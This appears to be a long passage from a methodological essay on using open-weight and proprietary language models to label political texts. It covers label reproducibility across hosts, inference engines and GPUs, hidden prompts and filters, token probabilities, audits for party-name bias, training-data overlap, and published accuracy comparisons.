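The 26 percent figure shows that the worst model's labels for most sentences were not fixed, but it doesn't mean that three-quarters of the labels would change if the researcher ran the job again. A sentence counts toward the 26 percent only if it got the same label on all hundred draws. If every sentence had a 1 percent chance of an unusual label on each draw, only 37 percent would meet that standard. The model could therefore have returned an unusual label on as few as 1.3 percent of draws. The true rate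 is probably higher, because the variation is likely to be concentrated in ambiguous sentences, some of which may get an unusual label on nearly half of draws.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that individual labels can change between runs even when the overall score barely moves. When they ran Gemma 4 three times on a task about political advertising, its F1 scores were 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. They also warn that a few label changes on influential observations can shift the estimates in the downstream analysis.

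Higton and colleagues found that for five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within hosts rather than from switching between them. For example, suppose the political scientist's requests for one sentence are split equally between two hosts. Host A labels the sentence right-wing 90 percent of the time and host B 50 percent of the time. Overall, 70 percent of the labels are right-wing, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within host A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within host B, an average of 0.17. Only the remaining 0.04 comes from the difference between the hosts. Sending every request to host A would cut the variance to 0.09, but the label would still change on some runs.

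Choosing one host is still worthwhile, and OpenRouter allows it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) fixed the OpenRouter host throughout each run and disabled fallbacks, which automatically switch to another host when the chosen one fails. It used two hosts for each model, checked the recorded host names afterwards and reported results for each host separately. That is good practice, but on Higton and colleagues' evidence, fixing the host would leave most of the variation in place for more than half of the models.

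Batching is a likely cause of the variation within hosts, since they serve many customers at once. The hosts may also run several kinds of GPU or update their software between requests. An outside user can't tell which of these causes the variation.

### Quantization and other differences between hosts

The same model name can cover different services. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied a sample of hosting companies in late 2025 and found 23 that offered the open-weight DeepSeek-V3/R1 models. They note that hosts may differ in the longest text they accept and in how they handle users' settings. A length limit won't matter for single sentences, but if a host cuts off a long speech or court judgment, the model sees only part of the text and may return a different label.

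Hosts also differ in quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and often runs faster. A model with 31 billion weights takes up about 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 31 at 8 bits and 15.5 at 4 bits. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, like the one Hilbig used, can't hold the 16-bit version.

Quantization saves memory by rounding a model's weights. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1 and a weight of 0.162 becomes 0.2. Practical methods reduce the errors by choosing a separate scale for each small group of weights, but the resulting model still differs slightly from the one its developer released.

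Quantization, which rounds a model's weights, can change labels when a replicator uses a version with different rounding or when a routing service mixes several versions in one job. It doesn't by itself make labels vary from run to run, because the software rounds the weights once and reuses the rounded weights. Suzuki's server ran an 8-bit version of Gemma and returned identical results each time.

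The same open-weight model can score very differently depending on which host runs it. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics exam 32 times through each of 11 hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that six hosts scored 93.3 percent, Microsoft Azure scored 80 percent, and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, scored 36.7 percent. Azure scored lower because it was running an old version of the vLLM engine that ignored the requested reasoning level and used medium for every request, not because of quantization.

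Microsoft fixed the problem within days, and Azure's score rose to 93.3 percent. A researcher who had labelled a corpus through Azure the week before could not have regenerated the labels after the fix, even though the weights were public and unchanged.

A difficult exam probably exaggerates the gaps, because the model has to reason at length. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language models as judges, is closer to annotation. It sent the same prompts to gpt-oss-120b at temperature zero through two hosts, and the verdicts matched in only 217 of 279 cases (78 percent). Some of the mismatches may be ordinary variation within each host, but in 28 cases the model chose a side through the first host and answered "Conflicting" through the other, while the reverse happened in only five. If such changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur less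 than once in 10,000 tries.

For the political scientist, a one-way shift in labels is worse than random noise. If a routing service sent the two parties' sentences to different hosts, the shift could create a false difference between the parties, like the one from the version change in the earlier example.

### The same weights in a different inference engine

Even researchers who run the model themselves have to choose an inference engine, the software that runs it. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 such engines and services. They compared five engines that researchers can install (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama), using the Transformers library as a reference. They ran five open-weight models on four benchmarks covering school mathematics, graduate-level science, factual questions and programming. Every engine used the same 16-bit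 weights, prompts and type of GPU, with the temperature set to zero. Each processed one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results.

The largest accuracy gap between engines in 20 comparisons was 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, got 78.5 percent of the school mathematics problems right with Transformers and 61.9 percent with Ollama. The two engines gave different answers on 27 percent of the problems, which is more than the gap because some answers went from wrong to right. But for the three Qwen3 models, the engines were within 0.4 points of each other on the same problems.

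Pape and colleagues traced much of the largest gap to hidden defaults. Ollama inserted an extra marker for the start of the text, even when the researchers told it to use their prompt as written. Removing the marker raised the model's score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to be chosen. Switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points. Such a penalty could matter for annotation because the codebook in the prompt usually contains the label words. If an engine applies the penalty to words in the prompt, it may penalize some labels and not others.

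Researchers can correct these defaults once they know about them, but smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues did so. Some engines store partial results from earlier prompts and reuse them, which changes the order of the additions. Turning this off changed one score on the science test by 3.5 points, equivalent to seven questions out of 198. Engines also break exact ties between tokens differently. PyTorch, which Transformers runs on, picks the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy's choice depended on which part of the GPU finished first. None of these features consistently helped or harmed accuracy.

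These are benchmarks rather than annotation tasks, and several reward long chains of reasoning in which an early difference can grow. A 16.6-point gap is unlikely when a model returns a one-word label for each sentence. Still, the results show that "we ran Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero" is an incomplete description of a method. Among 2,257 recent conference papers that ran open-weight models locally and shared no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36 percent named the inference engine.

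### A fixed setup and a changed one

Higton and colleagues got identical results across repeated runs on their own hardware, while Pape and colleagues found large gaps between setups, also on hardware they controlled. These findings are compatible because a fixed setup generally repeats its results, but changing the setup may change them. Pape and colleagues ran every combination of model and engine with 12 random seeds. On three of their four benchmarks, most combinations got exactly the same score every time, including the Ollama setup that was 16.6 points behind.

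Suzuki's results for labels fit the same pattern. On one model of GPU, with batch-invariant routines, the outputs were identical across repeated runs, restarts, different days and a second machine. When Suzuki moved the work to another model of Nvidia GPU with the same prompts, software and settings, 30 of 650 labels (4.6 percent) changed. Eleven days later, a second machine with that other GPU reproduced all of the new labels. The 4.6 percent is probably the best available estimate of how many labels would change for a replicator who used the same weights on a different model of GPU. However, it comes from one language model and one task, and nobody outside Suzuki's company has yet repeated the test.

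Running a model locally doesn't always make its output perfectly repeatable. In *Same Prompt, Different Answer* (2026), Rover, Siqueira and colleagues ran 4,104 tests at temperature zero in which models summarised scientific abstracts or extracted facts from them. Models behind APIs reproduced their output exactly 22.1 percent of the time, and local models 95.6 percent. Most of the differences changed the wording but not the meaning, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a label would change. In one check, a local copy of Llama 3 8B repeated every extraction exactly but only about 93 percent of its summaries. Rover and colleagues attributed the failures to the first run after the model had loaded, which suggests discarding a few warm-up requests before labelling.

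### What a researcher can control

The table shows which causes of variation the political scientist can remove. A rented GPU counts as her own machine here if she installs the software and can choose the same model of GPU again.

| Cause of variation | Her own machine | One chosen outside host | A routing service that picks the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sampling | She sets the temperature to zero | The same, if the host applies the setting | Depends on the host |
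| Other users' requests in the batch | She has no other users, and can send one request at a time or use batch-invariant routines | Remains | Remains |
| Inference engine and its defaults | She installs one version and keeps it | The host can change them without telling her | Differ between hosts |
| Quantization | She chooses the file | The host chooses, and may not disclose it | Differs between hosts |
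| Model of GPU | Stays the same while she can get that model | Usually unknown | Usually unknown |

A researcher using an outside host can only choose one, turn off fallbacks and check that the temperature setting has an effect, whether the weights are open or proprietary. With open weights, she can also move the work to a machine she controls.

That option has limits because the largest open-weight models need far more memory than one GPU has, and some models don't work with the batch-invariant routines. Suzuki couldn't run Qwen3.8-27B with them. Sending one request at a time is the simplest way to avoid batch effects, but it is slow for 100,000 sentences. She might instead send the sentences in fixed batches, in the same order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's account implies that identical batches should give identical results on the same hardware, but she would need to check this by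 running a few thousand sentences twice.

The political scientist can archive the weights, the engine and its settings, but she can't archive the GPU, and she will eventually have to change hardware because manufacturers replace their GPUs every few years. Suzuki suggests that anyone who moves to new hardware should rerun the whole job and list every output that changed. For her, that would mean relabelling all 100,000 sentences. If labels changed at the 4.6 percent rate that Suzuki found, about 4,600 sentences would get a different label, and she could then check whether the changes affected one party more than others.

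## What can be inspected in open and closed models

A reader who can regenerate the political scientist's labels may still doubt them, because the model could have reacted to something irrelevant in the text or almost chosen a different label. Checking this takes more access to the model than rerunning a script does. Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models restrict that access in two ways, separate from the version changes described earlier.

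Closed models are harder to inspect because of two problems. The first is the credit assignment problem. A closed service may surround its language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search or other tools, and outsiders can't tell which part produced the output. For example, a model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, so a good score may be due to the calculator. The second is the information restriction problem. The service returns text, but not the full probabilities behind it or the model's internal states, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

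Michaelov and colleagues work out what these problems mean for six research goals.

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can verify, such as proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the provider solves versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if it also solves credit assignment | Yes |
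| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle, if it solves all three problems | Yes |
| Explain it from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, but may need training data or code |

Annotation does not appear in the table. The political scientist's validation step comes closest to evaluating a model, because she uses 200 hand-labelled sentences to estimate how well the model will label the rest. The verdicts also assume a service that returns only text, but some APIs return a little more.

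### Hidden prompts and filters

OpenAI's API adds instructions that the user doesn't write. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right answer, which the model could not have learned in training. When he added an instruction to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his instruction had not replaced the hidden one. Users later extracted longer versions of the hidden prompt from the GPT-5 series. One version, posted in the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, sets the default wordiness of answers at 3 on a scale of 10. A model may garble or invent parts of the extracted text, but it is hard to explain how GPT-5 knew the date without a hidden prompt.

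The injected date changes the model's full input every day, even if the researcher's prompt stays the same. This will rarely matter for annotating economic ideology, but it could matter for a codebook that asks whether a sentence from 1987 refers to the current government. Developers in the same thread complained that the date confused some models when it conflicted with their data, and they asked for a way to turn it off.

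According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, ChatGPT uses a router to send each request to one of several models, and OpenAI keeps retraining the router, partly on how often users switch models. Smaller models take over once a user reaches the usage limit. Someone who pastes sentences into ChatGPT could therefore get labels from two models in one afternoon. Researchers can avoid this by using the API, which gives direct access to the reasoning models.

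Filters can remove labels after the model has produced them. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* explains that a blocked answer comes back empty, with a code for the reason. Researchers can relax the thresholds for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, which helps when labelling extremist speeches, but they can't examine the filter itself. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* mentions another component, a text watermark that may be missing if the user changes the temperature. The page does not describe the method, but watermarks usually work by nudging the choice of tokens, and a one-word label leaves little room for that.

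With open weights on her own machine, the political scientist can see every token that reaches the model. The template that formats her prompt may add text, but it comes with the model as a file she can read. Pape and colleagues could trace Ollama's extra start marker, described earlier, because the engine ran on their own hardware. If an outside company hosts the open weights, she again has to trust what it tells her about any text it adds.

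### Label probabilities

At temperature zero, the model's output hides how close the decision was. With open weights, a researcher can read the score *z* of each label the codebook allows and turn the scores into probabilities:

$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

This is the next-token formula from earlier, except that the sum covers only the permitted labels. Suppose the model scores the vague promise to back hard-working families at 0.2 for "left", 2.4 for "neutral" and 2.6 for "right". The probabilities are then 0.05, 0.43 and 0.52. For the clearer sentence in the first section, the probability of "right" was 0.82. Both sentences are labelled "right", but a second coder would be much more likely to dispute that label for the vague one.

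For labels longer than one token, *z* is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens. Scoring whole labels this way can give a different answer from generating text at temperature zero. Suppose the model gives "right" a probability of 0.40 and "very" 0.45, and after "very" it gives "right" 0.60 and "left" 0.40. At temperature zero it writes "very right", although the full label has a probability of only 0.27, while scoring whole labels picks "right". Researchers can avoid this discrepancy by using one-token codes, such as the digits 1 to 5.

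Scoring only the permitted labels also rules out invalid answers, but normalising the scores can hide cases where the model was unlikely to give any of those labels. If the model puts 99 percent of its probability on the opening words of a refusal, the formula still rescales whatever the labels received from the remaining 1 percent, and one label may end up with a high score. Saving the labels' total probability before normalising helps to identify these cases.

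Researchers can use these probabilities to choose doubtful sentences for a person to check, but the same cut-off can flag very different numbers of sentences for different models. In *Constructing Reliable Social Networks from Conversational Data* (2025), a rule that flagged every utterance whose top label had a probability below 0.99 picked out 73 of 3,393 utterances (2.15 percent) for Gemma4-31B and 802 (23.64 percent) for Qwen3.6-27B. The political scientist would do better to decide how many sentences she can recheck, say 1,000, and take the ones with the lowest top probability.

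Probabilities also help with scales. If "left" is −1, "neutral" 0 and "right" 1, the vague sentence gets a weighted average of about 0.5 instead of 1. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found that weighted averages gave better measurements on political science datasets than asking the model for a score or having it compare texts in pairs. The scores it gave directly tended to bunch around arbitrary numbers. According to *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), the benefit shrinks with larger models because they put so much probability on one answer that the average barely differs from it.

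Researchers can also ask a model to state its probabilities, which works with any service. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a model has no direct access to its own output distribution, so the stated numbers may not match it, but they can still be informative. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight Qwen3-32B for a probability for every category. In one of their datasets, five people had judged each news sentence. For sentences a model called factual or the writer's opinion, a higher stated probability for that label generally went with more human votes for it. This pattern did not appear for sentences the model called mixed.

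After Wang and Li corrected regression estimates with hand labels, keeping these probabilities also made the estimates more precise in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Without the correction, the probabilities helped in only five. Wang and Li did not compare stated probabilities with token probabilities, so it is unclear how much a researcher loses by using a closed model, though the loss is probably smaller than the argument about access suggests.

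### What proprietary services return now

The table covers token probabilities as the companies' documentation and forum replies describe them. For OpenAI the source is OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3 series | None |
| Claude, through the interface that mimics OpenAI's | None |
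| Open-weight model on the researcher's machine | Every token in the vocabulary |

Access to token probabilities has been shrinking in Google's Gemini models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why probabilities that worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash were missing from newer models, and was told that the 3.X models no longer return them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user reported that a classification script had stopped working that day.

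Even when a provider supports token probabilities, its models may not return them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that several GPT-5 models returned the probability of the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more candidates. One of those models later worked with 20 candidates, while its smaller version still failed. According to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another forum report, the list of probabilities was empty whenever the user required a fixed answer format. This is a problem for annotation because a fixed format is the standard way to prevent invalid labels.

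Services that return alternative tokens usually list only a few, and Google's limit is 20. *MoVa* (2025), a system for classifying moral values, rescales the probabilities of its two labels, 0 and 1, so that they add up to one. If the other label isn't among the top 20 tokens, it gives the chosen label a probability of exactly 1. The error is small, since a token outside the top 20 can't have a probability above about 5 percent. But all such texts then look equally certain, so researchers can't rank them by certainty. The problem is worse for two-token labels. If a label starts with "very", the list shows the possible second tokens only when the model chose "very" as the first.

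Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since the original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that returns the probability of any token a user specifies, and of none that gives access to internal states.

### Checking whether party names sway the labels

A reader of the manifesto study might suspect that the model labels a sentence right-wing partly because it contains the word "Conservative", and there is good reason to suspect this. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated an experiment that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer ran on ten human coders in 2018. The human coders judged whether 200 statements about immigration from Austrian manifestos were positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. All party references had been removed from the statements, and the coders saw each one with a randomly assigned party name or with none.

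Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran all five versions of every statement through GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B ten times at temperature zero. Adding the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name lowered it by 15.9 points. The centre-left Social Democrats' name also made a "positive" label more likely. The human coders reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

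Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affect models more than people, but the size of the gap depends on the regression used. The 13.9 points come from a regression that ignores differences between statements. In the regression that matched the human study, the Greens' name added 45.6 points for the language models and 22 for people. The 45.6 points probably describe the effect on a statement on the border between two labels, where a small influence can change the label. The average effect across all statements is smaller because many are clear whichever party is named.

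Using the party's name to label a statement may sometimes be sensible, since a promise of "modern and objective" immigration policy plausibly means something different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party. But if a political scientist uses the labels to compare parties, and the model inferred them from the parties' names, her regression partly measures the model's associations with the parties.

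**With archived open weights.** The reader first reruns the original sentences to confirm that the setup reproduces the published labels. Then he makes two more copies of every sentence that names a party, one with the names swapped and one with a neutral phrase such as "our party", and labels them with the same prompt. Suppose that the original labels put 30 percent of Conservative and 20 percent of Labour sentences in the right-wing category, and that neutral wording changes these to 27 and 23 percent. Then

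$$\beta_{\text{original}} = \ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} - \ln\frac{0.20}{0.80} \approx 0.54, \qquad \beta_{\text{neutral}} = \ln\frac{0.27}{0.73} - \ln\frac{0.23}{0.77} \approx 0.21$$

and more than half of the published difference came from the names. These figures are invented, but the calculation is all the audit requires. The label probabilities make it more sensitive. If "right-wing" falls from 0.90 to 0.65 when "Labour" replaces "Conservative", the label doesn't change, yet the reader can see the pull and estimate it from far fewer sentences.

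A researcher could also examine an open-weight model's internal states. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research facility, offers free access to these states for widely used open-weight models, so they wouldn't need the hardware. They might test whether the states still reveal a political party after its name has been removed from the text. A positive result would show that the information is present, but to find out whether the model uses it to choose a label, they would have to alter the states and see how the output changes.

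With a live proprietary model, the reader can run the same swap, since it needs only inputs and outputs, and half of Vallejo Vera and Driggers's models were proprietary. But it takes more work. Suzuki found that most proprietary models sometimes change a label on an identical prompt, so the reader has to send every version several times and check that swapping names changes more labels than repetition alone. Without probabilities, he sees an effect only when a label changes. He also has to resend the original sentences and compare the results with the published labels, in case the provider has updated the model without notice. If the names do affect the labels, he can't tell whether the language model or something around it is responsible, although that hardly matters for the manifesto study.

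A researcher whose model has been retired has only the saved labels. The researcher can have people code a fresh sample with the party names hidden and check whether the model's errors lean right for Conservative sentences and left for Labour ones. That would reveal a skew but not its cause, because the two parties' sentences differ in many other ways. Swapping the party names and running the sentences through the model's successor would test only the successor. The scheduled retirement of GPT-3.5 Turbo removes one of the four models from any repeat of the Austrian experiment, but anyone with a copy of the two Llama models can still test them.

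Asking the model whether the party name influenced it is a poor substitute in all three cases. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites experiments by Turpin and co-authors in which misleading cues in the prompt pushed models towards wrong answers. The models then gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the cues.

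### Training data

Open weights do not show what text a model was trained on. British manifestos have been online for decades, and the Benoit sentences and their codes are public, so a model's training data may include the answers to the test used to validate it. Michaelov and colleagues count unknown overlap between training and test data as a serious confound for both open-weight and closed models. Closed services add a further risk, because a provider that trains on its users' data may include a test set that a researcher has submitted.

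The presence of the manifestos' text in the training data matters even without the codes. If the model recognises a sentence from the 1987 Conservative manifesto, it can identify the party even after the name is deleted, and the audit above would understate the effect. The danger is greater for forecasting, because a model asked to predict the winner of the 1997 election from a manifesto already has the result in its training data. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for research with these models, says that conclusions from predicting outcomes from text are valid only if the training data and the text being studied don't overlap.

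A researcher who has only a model's weights can look for signs that her texts were in its training data. She can give the model the first half of a sentence and see whether it produces the rest word for word, or compare its accuracy on texts from before and after its training ended. Neither check is conclusive, since a model may have learned from a text without being able to reproduce it, and newer texts may be harder.

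Only a fully open model such as OLMo lets a researcher search the training text. Even then, a search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations, and the data may become unavailable, as the Pile did. The simplest protection, which works with any model, is to hand-label new sentences and keep the labels offline until the work is finished, so that no model can have trained on them.

### Whether validation is enough

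Michaelov and colleagues limit their argument to research that draws conclusions about models, whereas the political scientist draws conclusions about manifestos. She could reply that she needs to know only how often her annotator is wrong, not how it works, and that social scientists have always treated human coders this way, without inspecting their reasoning. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, for example, discovered their coders' party bias by experiment.

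*Large Language Models* argues that when researchers use a model to measure something for later analysis, valid results require a small validation sample to combine with the model's output, but do not require an open model. If a political scientist hand-labels a random sample of her corpus and compares those labels with the model's, she can estimate the errors in the labels she will use, whether they come from the model, a hidden prompt or a filter. She would be better off with a closed model and such a sample than with an open-weight model and no sample.

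I would accept most of that for a single finished dataset.

The reply leaves out three things, the first of which is which statements the model gets wrong. In the Austrian experiment, GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders, where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 for statements labelled with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for those labelled with the Freedom Party's. An overall score would have hidden this difference by averaging the two. The political scientist's 200 sentences include only 50 right-wing ones, perhaps 25 per party, so a gap of 20 percentage points in recall between the parties could be due to chance. She needs a larger sample or one of the methods, covered in a later section, for correcting estimates with hand labels.

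Validation also can't detect mistakes that the model and the hand coders share, a limit Wang and Li acknowledge for their correction method. If her coders saw the party names, they may have leaned the same way as the model, and the bias would show up as good agreement. The name-swapping test would catch the model's bias, but only while someone can still run it. She can reduce the problem by removing party names from the sentences before giving them to the coders and the model.

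Finally, many annotation papers do draw conclusions about models, including most of those that Baumann and colleagues reviewed. For example, "GPT-4o can code manifestos" is a claim about how the model will behave for the next researcher. A validation sample from one corpus can't support that claim if the provider may change the model or if a hidden component contributed to the results. The table at the start of this section applies in full to these papers.

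## Labelling accuracy of open and proprietary models

The political scientist can keep an open-weight model, rerun it and test it for party bias, but it is of little use to her if it labels her sentences badly. In published tests, recent open-weight models label about as accurately as proprietary ones on simple tasks and somewhat less accurately on complicated ones. Older tests, and tests of very small open models, found much wider gaps. These results only partly support many researchers' expectation that open-weight models will label badly because the most capable models are proprietary.

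### Thirty-four political science tasks

Hilbig ran the broadest of these tests in May 2026. He collected 34 labelling tasks from political science papers and public datasets, such as judging whether a tweet is uncivil or sorting party-platform statements into 21 policy topics. Most tasks had 500 texts with existing labels to check the models against. He ran five open-weight models on his laptop and four hosted models on their developers' servers.

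| Model | Where it ran | Mean F1 (34 tasks) | Mean accuracy (33 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.668 | 0.777 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.660 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Laptop | 0.648 | 0.770 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Laptop | 0.639 | 0.762 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | OpenAI | 0.632 | 0.748 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Laptop | 0.629 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3 14B | Laptop | 0.608 | 0.749 |
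| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Laptop | 0.593 | 0.744 |

The best laptop model, Gemma 4 31B, trailed Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.020 in F1 and by 0.7 percentage points in accuracy. Hilbig resampled the 34 tasks to see how much such gaps depended on his choice of tasks. The 95 percent interval for Claude's lead over Gemma was 0.005 to 0.038, so the lead is probably real but small. The interval for GPT-5.5's lead was −0.007 to 0.033, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 was better than Gemma. OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-5.4 nano, scored below both Gemma models.

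The best model on average may not be the best for a researcher's particular task, so Hilbig compared the best laptop model with the best hosted model on each task. The hosted model led by 0.015 on average, but the laptop model matched or beat it on 9 of the 34 tasks, including finding populist rhetoric in Italian manifestos. These figures slightly favor the laptop models, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck and the laptop group had five scores to choose from on each task, while the hosted group had four.

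The hosted group included DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, which commenters on the forum post *How far behind are open models?* also treat as open-weight. Counting it, open-weight models had the top score on 11 tasks, including two led by DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hilbig therefore partly measured the difference between a model small enough for a laptop and one that needs a server. That difference was hard to see here, since Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro were practically tied.

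The hosted models had their clearest advantage on complex tasks, which Hilbig defined as those whose reference labels used at least eight categories or that required several labels for each text. On these tasks, the best hosted model averaged 0.605 and the best laptop model 0.555. On simple tasks, which had fewer than three categories in the reference labels and a short prompt, the averages were 0.740 and 0.735. The political scientist's question, whether a sentence is a right-wing economic statement, belongs with the simple tasks. A colleague who wanted to code the same sentences with a long list of policy topics would have more reason to pay for a proprietary model.

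Some of the 0.05 gap on complex tasks may come from differences in how the models were run. OpenAI's models reasoned before answering, but Hilbig switched reasoning off for the laptop models. At least four of the five laptop models also used weights rounded to 4 bits, and all five received only written instructions about the answer format, whereas the companies' interfaces enforced it. If reasoning helps mainly with long codebooks, a laptop model allowed to reason might have come closer to OpenAI's models. Hilbig did not test this, and extra reasoning does not always improve labels.

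Scores varied far more between tasks than between models. The highest was 0.974, for judging whether a statement about an event follows from a text. Neither open nor proprietary models identified populist rhetoric reliably. Because populist sentences are rare, the best of the nine models scored only 0.455 on that task even though 90 percent of its labels were correct.

### Differences among open models

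Many comparisons of open and proprietary models include only one or two open models, and the result depends heavily on which ones are chosen. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) compares six open-weight models with each other on four tasks, using the same hardware and 4-bit quantization for all. The tasks were rating speakers' approval in EU Council debates, judging how distant a speech makes climate change seem, classifying the tone of economic news, and sorting New Zealand parliamentary speeches by policy topic.

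The best and worst models differed by more than 0.15 in average F1, ten times the average gap Hilbig found between the best hosted and the best laptop model. Hilbig's laptop models were closer together, with 0.055 between the best and worst. A different model did best on each task. Llama 3.1 was one of the two weakest models overall but did best at rating approval.

Model size was a poor guide to accuracy. GPT OSS (20 billion weights) and Qwen 3 (32 billion) tied for first place, while Llama 3.1 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) came last. Within the DeepSeek R1 family, the 8-billion version beat every larger one. McLaren and colleagues eventually found that DeepSeek had built this version on Llama and the next sizes up on Qwen 2.5, a difference the model names in Ollama do not indicate. A researcher who moved from the 8-billion to the 14-billion version, expecting a better version of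 the same model, would have got one with a different base that labelled less accurately.

Changes to the prompt also affected the models differently. Adding labelled examples raised DeepSeek R1's average F1 by about 0.05 but lowered the averages of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two strongest models, by about 0.04 and 0.03. On the climate task, telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist cut its score from 0.57 to 0.23, and asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 0.64. The same request cut DeepSeek R1's score on economic news from 0.71 to 0.47.

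Some of this variation is probably due to chance. The models ran at their default temperatures, between 0.6 and 1.0, so another run would have given somewhat different labels. Parts of the climate task also use very few texts. Only about 112 of its 1,037 sentences mention environmental impacts, and only about 45 of those get the final label, for whether the impact seems near or far. A change of 0.03 on such a task may be due to chance, but a fall from 0.57 to 0.23 is much less likely to be.

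These results make it hard to compare open and proprietary models fairly. Suppose the political scientist spends a week adjusting her prompt until GPT-5.5 labels her validation sentences well, then tries it once on Gemma. If Gemma does worse, the cause may be the prompt. McLaren and colleagues recommend starting with a plain prompt and no examples, running two or three candidate models on hand-labelled texts, and only then testing examples or other wording on the winner. This order puts the most influential choice, the model, first, although the evidence for it comes from four tasks and no proprietary models. Anyone who keeps adjusting the prompt should measure final accuracy on hand labels that were not used for the adjustments.

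### Earlier tests in which open models did worse

In November 2024, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues had three models classify 5,072 answers from a German panel survey (*Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, 2025). Panel members had explained why they took part, and the codebook divided their reasons into 22 categories, such as curiosity, duty or money. Two survey researchers had already coded the answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.91, so the reference labels were unusually reliable.

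GPT-4o reached a macro F1 (the average that counts every category equally) of about 0.7 with every prompt. Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo scored well below that, even when given one example per category, which raised their scores by 0.18. All three models did badly on the leftover categories, such as answers that gave no real reason. GPT-4o left more than 60 percent of these answers uncategorised, apparently because it treated "don't know" or "???" as a missing answer.

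This wide gap reflects the models' size as much as their openness. The Llama model had 3 billion weights, about a tenth as many as Gemma 4 31B. Von der Heyde and colleagues chose it because the larger Llama 3.2 models weren't available in Europe, and because Meta had not tuned them for conversation in several languages. The task was also in German, and it had many categories, the kind of task on which Hilbig later found the hosted models strongest. A current open model of moderate size would probably still trail a proprietary one on these answers, but by less.

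In that study, a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, was more accurate than GPT-4o with prompting alone. An earlier research team had trained it on about 5,000 of the coded answers. Its median F1 across categories was 0.83, against 0.72 for the best GPT-4o prompt. After von der Heyde and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 4,048 coded answers, it overtook the support vector machine.

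*Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with models that are now several generations old. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Google's FLAN-T5-XXL, on two yes-or-no questions about tweets from US news outlets. The questions were whether a tweet was political and whether it mentioned an "exemplar", meaning a person the journalist uses to illustrate the story.

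Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues compared models at identifying political content and exemplars. DistilBERT, a small encoder classifier that anyone can download, scored highest on both. GPT-4 equalled it on political content, the best result of any language model on that task. With a generic prompt and no examples, however, GPT-4 found only about one in ten exemplars and did worse than any other model. The team concludes that researchers don't have to choose between accuracy and openness, because the most accurate method was open.

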